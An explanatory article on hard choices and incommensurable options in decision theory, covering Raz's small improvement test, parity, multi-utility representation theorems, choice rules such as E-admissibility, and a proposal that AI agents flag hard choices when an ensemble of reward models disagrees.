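# Flagging hard choices in machine learning agents with ensembles and sets of utility functions

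## What makes a choice hard, and why a single score cannot show it

In decision theory and the philosophy of value, a hard choice is one between options where neither is better and the two are not equally good. Most machine learning agents cannot represent such a choice, because they give every option a single score and choose the highest, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher. A proposed remedy is to give the agent several scoring rules and have it flag a hard choice when they disagree. But the rules can also disagree because of limited data or noise, or because the options are tied, so judging how useful a flag is requires knowing what makes a choice hard and how hard choices differ from these other cases.

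Decision theory starts from an agent's attitudes to pairs of options. The agent may prefer A to B, written A ≻ B, or be indifferent between them, written A ~ B, ranking them exactly level. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity is the axiom that these attitudes chain. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, and the same conclusion follows if either A ≻ B or B ≻ C is replaced by an indifference. If an agent with finitely many options satisfies both axioms, there is a utility function u that assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, and u(A) = u(B) exactly when A ~ B. These numbers need not measure any feeling. In the economist's usual example, given in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges over 5 apples and 2 oranges at the same price shows a preference for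 the first bundle, and u gives that bundle the higher number.

Completeness is the axiom in dispute. The standard counterexample comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a student in wartime France torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother, who needed him. The student found neither option better, but he also did not consider them equal, as he would two identical banknotes. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and an agent who faces them has incomplete preferences.

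### The small improvement test

In 1986 Joseph Raz gave a test that could show whether the student is just indifferent. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat this test as the origin of the modern debate, though economists had discussed a version for preferences since the 1950s. Applied to the student, the test works as follows.

1. Let A be leaving for Britain and B staying at home. The student prefers neither to the other.
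2. Let A+ be leaving by a somewhat safer route. He prefers A+ to A.
3. Suppose that he is indifferent between A and B. Then A+ ≻ A and A ~ B, and by transitivity A+ ≻ B.
4. Ask him about A+ and B. He still has no preference. The supposition in step 3 was therefore false, and A and B are incommensurable.

Only step 3 uses transitivity. The same steps show why no utility function can reproduce the student's attitudes. Step 1 requires u(A) = u(B) and step 2 requires u(A+) > u(A), so u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts step 4.

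The improvement must be large enough that the person judging definitely finds the option better than before. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, applies the test to a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and improves the pie with a dollop of whipped cream. If one dollop falls within the eater's margin of error, she suggests adding a second and some cinnamon, until the pie is definitely tastier than it was. Too small an improvement would make ordinary ties look like hard choices, which is a risk whenever the test is run on noisy data.

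The word "incommensurable" has no settled meaning. Chang uses it only for things that share no unit of measurement, which may still be easy to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies it to any two items when neither is better and they are not equally good, and Wang does the same. In this wider use, the word describes options, not the goals behind them. Apples and oranges differ in kind, for example, but a consumer may easily rank every basket of them. A hard choice also need not be important or painful. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, points out that a lemon tart and an eclair can fit the pattern as well as two careers can, though most people wouldn't agonise over the pastries. A machine that detected incommensurability perfectly would therefore still need another way to tell which flagged choices are worth a person's time.

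### Rival accounts of what the test detects

Raz concluded that options that fit the pattern are incomparable, meaning that no relation of relative value holds between them. Chang objects that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, and it is hard to see how they could if no such relation held. Raz answered that wanting one of two incomparable fruits can make it rational to choose that one. Chang replies that the want either was already counted in the comparison, and is now counted twice, or turns the choice into a different one. A machine built on Raz's view needs a "no ranking" verdict separate from "equal", and further data about the options should never change that verdict into a ranking.

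Chang's own account is parity, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Her argument for it starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Imagine a series of gradually worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang holds that one small step along the series cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics reply that the same kind of argument would "prove" that no number of grains makes a heap. Parity is awkward for a machine because it is not transitive: two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges*, imagine a recruitment system that compares Alex, a philosopher, with Connie, a computer scientist.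 Alex is on a par with Connie and would still be on a par with her if he had one more publication, even though the extra publication would make him a better candidate. A system that sorted candidates into bins of equals would put Connie and both versions of Alex in the same bin and lose the difference between the two versions, so Sahlgren and Laitinen conclude that believers in parity must settle for partial rankings.

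John Broome, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, argues that incommensurability is nothing more than vagueness. He compares it to colour, where some colours are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some definitely are not, and others are borderline. A "sharpening" is one exact way of drawing the boundary, and a comparison is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. On this view, "better" works the same way, and the comparison between the student's options is borderline. Broome once based his argument on a principle about vague comparisons, but he now admits that it has counterexamples. He relies more on gradation. As the prospects of reaching Britain improve, the case for leaving seems to strengthen smoothly, with no middle range where improvements make no difference. Chang objects that if the matter were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational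 to settle it arbitrarily, which does not fit choices like the student's. If Broome is right, a machine could treat each sharpening as a complete ranking and check whether the rankings agree. We should also expect its flags to come in degrees.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008), which builds on an idea of Joshua Gert's, defines comparisons of value by what a rational person may prefer. A is better than B if we are rationally required to prefer A, the two are equal if we are rationally required to be indifferent, and they are on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either one. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, model this with a set of permissible orderings. A is better than B when every ordering in the set ranks A higher, and the two are incommensurable when the orderings disagree. If nearly all the orderings rank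 A higher, A is "almost better". For example, Einstein might be almost better than Schumann in genius, while the comparison between Einstein and Bach stays open. Of all the accounts, this one comes closest to a design for a machine, since a collection of scoring rules can stand in for the set of orderings. But each rule must be one a reasonable person could hold. Rules that differ only through accidents of training do not meet this condition, so the share of them that favors A does not measure how close A is to being better.

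On the epistemic view, one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but people cannot tell which. Wang calls this a minority position and does not argue against it. Chang argues against it with the example of an eater who has tasted two desserts. The eater has all the information there is about which tastes better to her now, yet may still judge that neither does, with or without cream added to one. A defender can answer that "tastier" has a sharp boundary that nobody, including the eater, can locate. Sahlgren and Laitinen note that someone who holds this kind of view has no objection in principle to a system that ranks everything, because a good enough model would track the true order. Every flag would then reflect only ignorance of that order. Flags would disappear as data accumulated if the ignorance could be cured. Otherwise they would persist just as they would on Raz's view, and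 no experiment on the machine could show which view was correct.

### How agents with several objectives choose now

An agent with several objectives usually reduces them to one number through scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores. In Wang's example, the planning module of a self-driving car scores each candidate path on factors such as safety, comfort and progress, then takes the path with the best weighted total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. *The Specification Trap (2025)* goes further and argues that the weighted sum arbitrarily suppresses incommensurability, because "there is no right weighting to know".

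An agent might score a basket of fruit as w times the number of apples plus (1 − w) times the number of oranges. Three apples and 4 oranges then score 4 − w, while 1 apple and 7 oranges score 7 − 6w. The first basket scores higher when w is above 0.6, the second scores higher when w is below 0.6, and they tie at 3.4 when w is exactly 0.6. At any single weight, the agent reports either a preference or a tie. But if every w from 0.4 to 0.8 is reasonable, the ranking depends on which reasonable weight is used. The first basket loses by 3.6 to 4.6 at 0.4 and wins by 3.2 to 2.2 at 0.8. Adding an apple to the first basket raises its score to 4 at every weight, but it still loses at 0.4 and wins at 0.8. The extra apple would break the tie if 0.6 were the only weight, but it doesn't settle the choice across the whole range.

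A single score still fails if we add a margin, declaring a preference only when two scores differ by at least some amount m and otherwise calling the choice hard. A margin can represent a choice that stays hard after one small improvement, but not after two in a row. Suppose that a basket and two successive improvements of it are all hard to compare with a rival, and that each improvement is clearly better than the last version. The clear preferences put the best version at least 2m above the original. But both score less than m away from the rival, so they must be less than 2m apart. The fruit example has this pattern, since the first basket still scores lower than its rival at w = 0.4 after a second extra apple (4.4 against 4.6). Only a third extra apple settles the comparison at every reasonable weight.

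The alternative to scalarisation is to keep the objectives separate and list the Pareto optimal options, those that no other option matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on how far donated livers should travel. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies, recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance for each, discarded those that were not Pareto optimal, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. *The Specification Trap* presents such lists as the standard technical response to incommensurable values, because they do not force the options into a total order.

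Still, a Pareto list is a poor detector of hard choices. A basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a basket of 1 apple and 7 oranges are both Pareto optimal, since each has more of one fruit. Both are on the list whether a consumer is indifferent between them, finds them incommensurable or clearly prefers the first, because the list depends only on the counts of fruit and not on how the consumer trades one against the other. Easy choices get onto the list as well. In Wang's deliberately absurd example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal if cake is among the objectives. Wang grants that engineers intend the list only as a first filter, but he objects that no later step in the usual pipeline separates hard cases from the others.

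### Four situations that look alike

Many current systems learn their scoring rule from human choices. People compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers to a question, and a program adjusts a model until it tends to give the higher score to the output they chose. The resulting reward model is a utility function learned from data, which developers use to train or steer an agent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* points out that a single reward model cannot represent incomplete preferences, and cites experiments that found such preferences in people. An ensemble is a finite collection of reward models, called members, that all score the same options. The members may differ because they learned from different samples of the data or started from different random settings. Wang proposes an ensemble that counts one option as better than another only when every member scores it higher.

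Members can split for reasons unrelated to hardness. In a tie, the options are equally good, and small errors push some members toward one and some toward the other. When information is missing, one option may be clearly better, but the members have seen too little to learn which. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. The student would be in that position if he did not know whether boats were still crossing to Britain, but Wang argues that he could know exactly what each course would achieve and still be unable to decide. Members can also split because people disagree. If half the consumers love apples and half love oranges, each may have a complete ranking of the baskets, but the pooled data will still look divided. The table shows what should happen, in principle, when someone probes each kind of split.

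| Source of the split | Improve one option slightly | Gather more data | Ask one person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard choice | Split can remain | Split remains | Split remains |
| Tie | Improved option wins | Tie remains | Tie remains |
| Missing information | Split can remain | Split shrinks | Split can remain |
| Disagreement between people | Split can remain | Split remains | Split disappears |

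The small improvement test therefore rules out a tie but leaves the other possibilities open. To show that the choice is hard, an experimenter would also have to show that the split persists with more data and exists within a single person's judgments.

An agent built on a language model can write that a choice is hard, and Wang accepts that his argument about optimisers does not apply directly to such agents. But what the model writes may not reflect whether the choice is hard. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested leading models on problems in which the stated preferences sometimes settled the answer and sometimes did not, either because information was missing or because no solution existed. The models systematically failed to tell the settled cases from the unsettled ones. These problems come from social choice, the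 theory of combining many people's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about a single agent's hard choices.

The difference may already be missing from the training data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* notes that people who supply comparisons must generally state a preference and cannot answer that the options are incomparable. Someone who cannot rank two answers still has to pick one, and that pick looks the same in the data as a random pick between equally good ones or a slight preference.

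## Theorems on representing incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent attitudes that no single score can. Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y, by the agent's lights". A set U of utility functions represents the agent's preferences if, for every pair of options,

x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Economists call this a multi-utility representation. If all members of U give x and y the same score, the agent is indifferent. If no member scores x lower and at least one scores it higher, the agent prefers x. If one member scores x higher and another scores y higher, neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x holds, and the options are incommensurable. Sartre's student can be represented with just two members, u₁ for the Free French cause and u₂ for his mother. Suppose leaving scores 10 on u₁ and 0 on u₂, written (10, 0), and staying scores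 (0, 10). A safer route might raise leaving to (11, 1). Both members score the safer route above the old one, but u₁ still scores it above staying and u₂ still scores it below, as in Raz's test.

Wang's unanimity rule is slightly stricter, since the agent prefers an option only if every member scores it strictly higher. The two versions differ only when a member scores two options equally. For example, the definition above ranks (10, 5) over (10, 0), but Wang's rule does not, because u₁ gives both the same score. Trained models seldom produce exactly equal scores, so engineers can mostly ignore the difference, but it matters for some of the theorems.

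### Which preferences a set can represent

Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, cite a result by Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that, for a plain list of options, a representing set exists whenever the preferences are transitive and reflexive, meaning that each option is at least as good as itself. One such set contains a function u_z for each option z, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. If x is not at least as good as y, then u_y ranks y above x, because it gives y a 1 and x a 0.

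These members are crude two-level scores that nobody would use to rank careers or desserts, so the existence of a set is no evidence that it reflects anyone's considered views. A set can still reproduce the intransitivity of Chang's parity, because incommensurability need not be transitive even though ≿ always is. The student's old and safer routes are both incommensurable with staying, but the safer route is better than the old one.

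The theory becomes more demanding once options carry risk. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and a member's expected score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a single expected-utility function from axioms in the 1940s, though they doubted that completeness was a reasonable idealisation. Aumann (1962) dropped the completeness axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He looked for one function that gives p a higher expected score than q whenever the agent prefers p, and the same score whenever the agent is indifferent. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that an agent that maximises such a function never picks an option when it prefers another one on offer. But the function ranks every pair, so it doesn't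 show which pairs the agent could not rank. Aumann (1964), in a correction also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Later authors looked for a whole set of functions. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells proved a theorem in 1998 for every case with finitely many outcomes. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved one in 2004 for lotteries over a compact space of prizes, such as all the amounts between 0 and 100 dollars. They showed that preferences satisfy three conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≿ q exactly when p's expected score is at least as high as q's under every u in U.

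1. **Reflexivity and transitivity.** Any set of functions produces preferences with these properties, so no set can represent preferences that lack them.
2. **Independence.** For any lottery r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing the same chance of the same thing into both sides changes nothing. This is why each member can score a lottery by a probability-weighted average.
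3. **Continuity.** If p ≿ q holds all the way along a sequence of pairs of lotteries, it also holds for the pair that the sequence approaches.

The independence axiom suits preferences over lotteries, but not over mixtures in general. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) remark in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that few people's preferences satisfy it for blends of coffee, milk and sugar. A person who likes coffee with milk may dislike it with a lot of sugar added. The axiom is easier to defend for lotteries because the person gets only one of the outcomes, not a blend.

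Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose an agent puts lives first and uses comfort only to break ties. Let x be a life saved, y nothing at all, and z some extra comfort. The agent then prefers any lottery that gives x with positive probability α, and y otherwise, to z. As α shrinks towards zero, the lottery approaches y, but the agent prefers z to y. No set of utility functions can represent these preferences, because every member u would need αu(x) + (1 − α)u(y) ≥ u(z) for every positive α. In the limit this gives u(y) ≥ u(z), so the set would rank y at least as high as z, contradicting the agent's preference. A designer who wants safety to take absolute priority over comfort can't get this from any ensemble of expected scores.

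The proof that the conditions suffice is geometric. It treats each lottery as a list of probabilities and calls the difference p − q favourable if p ≿ q. By independence and transitivity, multiplying a favourable difference by a positive number or adding two favourable differences gives another, so the favourable differences form a convex cone. By continuity, the cone contains its boundary, so a hyperplane separates it from any difference outside it. Each such hyperplane corresponds to a utility function, and U is the set of all these functions.

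Dubra and his colleagues left open whether the theorem also holds for simple lotteries, which give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes, when the set of possible outcomes is arbitrary. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that it does if that set is finite or countable. If the set is uncountable, some preferences satisfy the axioms but have no set of utility functions that represents them. McCarthy and colleagues find the same divide in mixture spaces, which generalise lotteries to anything that can be combined in proportions. The countable case covers machines that write text, since every answer is a finite string and there are only countably many of those.

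A bigger practical problem is that U may have to be infinite. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, each option has a quality level and a location, and one option is at least as good as another exactly when its quality exceeds the other's by at least the distance between their locations. If the locations lie in a plane, the differences in quality and location that make one option at least as good as another form a round cone, which no finite number of flat boundaries can enclose exactly. Ten members of U would define a shape with at most ten flat sides that contains the cone and a little more, so an agent using them would rank some pairs that it should leave unranked.

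### Uniqueness, and the wrong set

An ordinary expected-utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, but a set of utility functions is less tightly fixed. Dubra and his colleagues proved, and McCarthy and colleagues generalised, that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone once we add the constant functions. We can therefore add to a set any function built by multiplying its members by positive numbers, shifting them by constants, adding them together and taking limits, without changing the preferences.

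In particular, adding the average of two utility functions already in the set does not change how any two options compare. If u₁ and u₂ both score x at least as high as y, so does their average. If they rank x and y in opposite orders, the pair was already incommensurable and remains so. The same holds under Wang's stricter rule. In the previous section's fruit example, where every weight on apples from 0.4 to 0.8 was reasonable, the agent therefore needs only the functions with weights 0.4 and 0.8.

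So the number of members on each side of a split has no meaning of its own. Suppose u₁ scores leaving at 10 and staying at 0, u₂ does the reverse, and we add nine mixtures that each put about 90 percent of the weight on u₁. Ten of the eleven members now favour leaving, though the set still represents the same preferences. Calling leaving "almost better" in Hájek and Rabinowicz's sense requires a weight for each ordering, which the theorems do not provide.

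The theorems start from preferences and prove that a set of utility functions representing them exists, but they don't establish that an agent has the right set. An engineer with an ensemble starts from the set instead, and any set of scoring rules produces preferences that satisfy all three conditions. Even twenty reward models that differ only in their random starting points produce coherent incomplete preferences, so satisfying the conditions is no evidence that the models' disagreements mark hard choices. The definition does show which mistakes to expect. Missing members can only cause the agent to miss hard choices, and members that don't belong can only cause it to flag choices that aren't hard. An ensemble can have both faults at once.

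Using every utility function that fits the data does not solve the problem. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, studies the set of all functions that agree with a given list of comparisons. With finitely many options, these functions all agree on exactly the comparisons on the list and those that follow from them by transitivity. If nobody asked about a pair and transitivity does not settle it, the functions disagree and the agent flags the pair. This flag reflects a missing comparison, but it looks the same as a flag on the student's choice. Bosi and colleagues allow functions to leave some options unscored, so a pair goes unranked either because two functions conflict or because no function scores both options. An agent could at least distinguish these cases by recording which one occurred. Learning the functions from people's choices is a further statistical problem, for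 which Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, need explicit assumptions about error.

### When beliefs are imprecise too

Members can disagree about how likely the outcomes are, as well as about how good they are. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in tastes, with one probability function and many utility functions, from indecisiveness in beliefs, with one utility function and many probability functions. Suppose the student is certain that he values reaching Britain at 10, failing to reach it at 0 and staying at 5, but can say only that his chance of getting across is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected score of leaving then runs from 4 to 7, so the members disagree about whether leaving is better than staying. If news from the harbour narrowed the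 range to between 0.6 and 0.7, every member would rank leaving higher. Disagreement in beliefs is epistemic uncertainty, but it violates completeness just as disagreement in tastes does.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane treated both kinds together in 1995. Each member of the set is then a pair, a probability function with a utility function, and the agent compares expected scores across the pairs. Averaging the probabilities and the utilities separately can reverse a ranking that every pair shares. For example, suppose a plan yields prize A if some event happens and prize B if it does not, while doing nothing scores 1. One member gives the event a probability of 0.9 and values A at 10 and B at −10. The other gives it a probability of 0.1 and values A at −10 and B at 10. Both give the plan an expected score of 8, so both rank it above doing nothing. If an engineer averages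 the probabilities to 0.5 and the values to 0, the plan scores 0 and ranks below doing nothing. Averaging the two expected scores instead gives 8, which preserves the shared ranking.

### Choosing from more than two options

An agent that faces three or more options needs a rule for which ones remain eligible. Maximality keeps an option if no rival beats it for every member of the set. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, keeps an option if at least one member scores it at least as high as every other option. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* presents Levi's rule in its original setting, where the set contains probability functions, but the same definition works for utility functions. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces maximality to Aumann's 1962 paper and names Peter Walley as a later advocate.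 Both rules reduce to maximising expected utility if the set has one member. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives separate axioms for each rule.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that under maximality a different member of the set may support an option against each rival, while under E-admissibility one member must support it against all of them. If we require strict unanimity, as Wang does, every E-admissible option is therefore also maximal. With the weaker definition, ties can make an option E-admissible but not maximal. For example, (10, 0) and (10, 5) tie for best under u₁, so both are E-admissible, but only (10, 5) is maximal.

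Suppose u₁ and u₂ give three options the scores a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6). u₁ and u₂ rank every pair in opposite orders, so all three options are maximal. But u₁ scores a highest and u₂ scores b highest, so c is not E-admissible. Adding a member that averages u₁ and u₂ makes c E-admissible, because that member scores a and b at 5 each and c at 6. More generally, a mixture with weight w on u₁ scores a at 10w, b at 10(1 − w) and c at 6, so c is best whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

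Adding the average changed no pairwise verdict, but it changed what the agent may choose, so two ensembles can represent exactly the same preferences and still permit different choices from a menu of three. Nobody could predict this result from the flags on pairs, since without the average, c is E-admissible against a alone and against b alone, but not when both are present. A designer who uses Levi's rule must therefore decide whether to include mixtures in the set. If the members are the ends of a range of reasonable weights, the mixtures are reasonable too, and it would be odd to rule out the compromise. But if the members are two moral views that reject any trade-off, a mixture is a view that neither side holds.

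The designer should also avoid adding only the equal mixture, because "equal" depends on units. Multiplying every score from u₂ by ten changes no preference, but the options become (10, 0), (0, 100) and (6, 60), and the equal mixture now scores b highest, at 50 against 33 for c. A mixture with ten times as much weight on u₁ as on u₂ still favours c. The family of all mixtures is the same whatever the units, so including all of them avoids an arbitrary choice.

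Now replace c by (4, 4). It is still maximal, since u₂ scores it above a and u₁ scores it above b. But no mixture of u₁ and u₂ makes it best. For any weight w, a scores 10w and b scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them scores 5 or more, while c scores 4. If the agent can toss a fair coin between a and b, (4, 4) is hard to justify, because the coin toss has an expected score of 5 under both functions. Evren discusses this pattern, in which an agent cannot rank any two of three lotteries but prefers an even mixture of two of them to the third. He notes that a refined test of which choices preferences can justify excludes the third lottery. He also identifies a class of preferences for which, whenever the agent can randomise freely, an option is maximal exactly when it is best for some function in the representing set. Where a coin toss is impossible or unacceptable, the case against (4, 4)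 is weaker, because the agent must choose between an extreme and a poor compromise.

Other rules select a single option more often. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the two rules above with alternatives that include Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected score across the members. In the examples above, it picks c whether c is (6, 6) or (4, 4), because a and b each have a minimum score of 0. An agent could use Γ-maximin to choose an option after finding a split, but not to detect one, because the rule ranks the options even when the members conflict.

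### The sweetened box

All these rules compare expected scores, and it is not obvious that they should. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) raised the problem with a case like this. An agent cannot rank two prizes, A and B. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes into the left box and which into the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. The agent knows all this but not how the coin landed. Should it take the box with the dollar?

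Suppose u₁ assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, u₂ assigns 0 to A and 10 to B, and both add 1 for the dollar. Before anyone opens a box, the expected utility under each function is 5 for the left box and 6 for the right. Both functions rank the right box higher, so the agent takes it, along with the dollar, and raises no flag. Once the agent knows the contents, the two functions disagree about which box is better.

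| Coin | Left box | Right box | u₁: left, right | u₂: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B + dollar | 10, 1 | 0, 11 |
| Tails | B | A + dollar | 0, 11 | 10, 1 |
| Unknown | A or B | B or A, + dollar | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |

Hare's answer, given in his title, is that the agent should take the right box. It offers the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar, so the agent has a reason to take it and no reason to prefer the left. The opposing argument is that the agent already knows it would have no preference between the boxes after looking inside, however the coin landed, and it seems strange to hold a preference now that it would certainly drop with more information. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* states a general form of this argument, the Never Worse Principle: if one option never does worse than another, you should not disprefer it. The agent can't rank the boxes'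 contents in either case, so the left box never does worse than the right. By this principle, then, the agent should not prefer the right box.

Doody argues that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences that obeys the Never Worse Principle must violate transitivity. The conflict appears with a third box that holds whatever the left box holds, plus a dollar. The agent should prefer this box to the left one, because it is better on both heads and tails. The third box also gives an even chance of A plus a dollar or B plus a dollar, as the right box does, so an agent that cares only about prizes and their chances is indifferent between the third box and the right one. By transitivity, the agent then prefers the right box to the left, which violates the Never Worse Principle. To keep the principle, the agent must either give up transitivity, which can expose it to money pumps, or distinguish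 between boxes that offer the same chances of the same prizes.

The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok cannot settle this dispute, because its setup assumes one side's answer before any axioms are imposed. Its options are lotteries, which specify only prizes and their probabilities. The third box and the right box are therefore the same option, since a lottery doesn't specify which prize is where when the coin lands heads. An engineer has to make the same decision explicitly. An agent can compute each member's expected score and then check for unanimity, or it can check for unanimity in every possible outcome and flag the choice if the members ever split. Checking every outcome would flag a great many choices, since for most real plans the members disagree in some possible future. Comparing expected scores avoids this, but the agent then gives no warning of conflicts that it knows it will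 meet.

The comparison of lotteries also complicates the idea that hard choices persist as data accumulate, because here more information creates the hard choice. An agent that compares expected scores prefers the right box until it looks inside, and then it raises a flag. Anyone testing whether such an agent's flags persist with more data about people's preferences should therefore hold fixed what the agent knows about the outcomes.

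Unanimity over the boxes also depends on the coin being nearly fair. If heads has probability p, the expected value of u₁ is 10p for the left box and 11 − 10p for the right, so the right box is better under u₁ only when p is below 0.55. It is better under u₂ only when p is above 0.45. An agent that knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 would flag the choice before opening either box, even though it compares lotteries.

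## The philosophical argument for an ensemble that must agree

Wang (2025) proposes an ensemble whose members all score options on the same objectives but weight them slightly differently. The unanimity rule then determines what the agent prefers. The proposal is a response to what Wang calls the identification problem, the claim that agents built as optimisers cannot tell when they face a hard choice.

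An optimiser chooses the option that does best on its objectives. If it has several objectives, it can either use scalarisation, which ranks every pair of options, or list the Pareto optimal options, which does not separate hard choices from easy ones. Wang concludes that this limitation comes from the agents' design and that more data or longer training would not remove it.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that options on a par in Chang's sense do not fit the single objective function that every application of machine learning needs. He grants that a single utility function might still work for other choices if we could reliably identify the hard ones, but he sees no obvious way to know in advance when hard choices will arise. Wang uses an ensemble to try to identify them in advance.

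The identification argument, that optimisers cannot identify hard choices, applies only to agents that stop at one weighted sum or at a Pareto list. This covers many current designs but not every optimiser. A program can hold five objective functions that each return one number, then decide by a rule that does not return a single number. Wang's remedy depends on this, since the members of its ensemble are ordinary scalarised models.

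### Blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability

Wang argues that three alignment problems follow. One of these, blockage, affects developers who try to align an agent by giving it several objectives, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. These objectives conflict on some requests, and no weighting is uniquely right. A scalarising agent settles such cases with whatever weights its engineers chose, and nobody learns of the conflict.

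An agent with a single score is untrustworthy because its users cannot tell which of its recommendations depend on a weight that they could reasonably reject. It recommends one career over another in the same way that it recommends a good hotel over a bad one. A person torn between the two careers knows that the choice is hard, and may wait or ask a friend for advice.

Methods that learn what people want from what they choose can be unreliable. Goodman's example is Alice, who picks apple pie over lemon sorbet and likes pie better with whipped cream. On the standard model, we can infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty as the sorbet and predict that she will tend to choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the two desserts are on a par for her, neither conclusion is sound.

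Of the three, blockage follows most directly from the identification argument. Untrustworthiness also depends on how users would respond to a flag, which is an empirical question. Unreliability would remain in an ensemble whose members learned from the same forced choices, because the fault is in the data. The members might then disagree about Alice's desserts only because she picked pie on some days and sorbet on others.

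Wang considers human review of the agent's decisions insufficient in many settings, although it looks like a simpler remedy. A person cannot check every decision when an agent makes thousands. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes bringing people in specifically at hard choices, which requires a machine that can recognise them.

### The jury

Wang models the ensemble on Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of the set of permissible orderings to a jury. Each juror ranks the options in one permissible way, and the rankings together determine the jury's judgment. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that the comparison also fits one ambivalent person, as if that person had somewhat conflicting jurors in their head. An ensemble needs this second reading, because the jurors then represent conflict within one set of values rather than disagreement between users.

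Hájek and Rabinowicz derive the requirement for unanimity, rather than a majority, from their definition of "better", on which A is better than B if everyone ought to prefer A. If even one permissible ordering ranks B higher, a person may prefer B without making a mistake, so A is not better. This argument supports requiring unanimity in an ensemble only if the dissenting members are reasonable. Otherwise, a single badly trained member can prevent the ensemble from ranking any pair of options.

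Wang offers this as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. The version of the paper posted in April 2025 evaluated two technical solutions and recommended the ensemble, which it said "appears most promising". The version presented in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, still reports no experiment. So far, the case for the ensemble is an argument about what such a system would do if its members had the right weights.

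### Lisbon or Barcelona

For example, a program that plans holidays might score each city out of ten for price, with cheaper cities scoring higher, and for architecture. Lisbon scores 8 for price and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 and 8.5. Five ensemble members put weights of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on price and the rest on architecture. The table gives each member's scores, rounded to two decimals, for Barcelona, Lisbon and two improved versions of Lisbon.

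| Weight on price | Barcelona (4, 8.5) | Lisbon (8, 4) | Lisbon (8.2, 4) | Lisbon (10, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.70 | 5.60 | 5.68 | 7.60 |
| 0.45 | 6.48 | 5.80 | 5.89 | 7.80 |
| 0.50 | 6.25 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 8.00 |
| 0.55 | 6.03 | 6.20 | 6.31 | 8.20 |
| 0.60 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 6.52 | 8.40 |

With weight w on price, Lisbon scores 4 + 4w and Barcelona scores 8.5 − 4.5w. Lisbon scores higher only when w is above 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53. Three members therefore favour Barcelona and two favour Lisbon, so the agent flags the choice.

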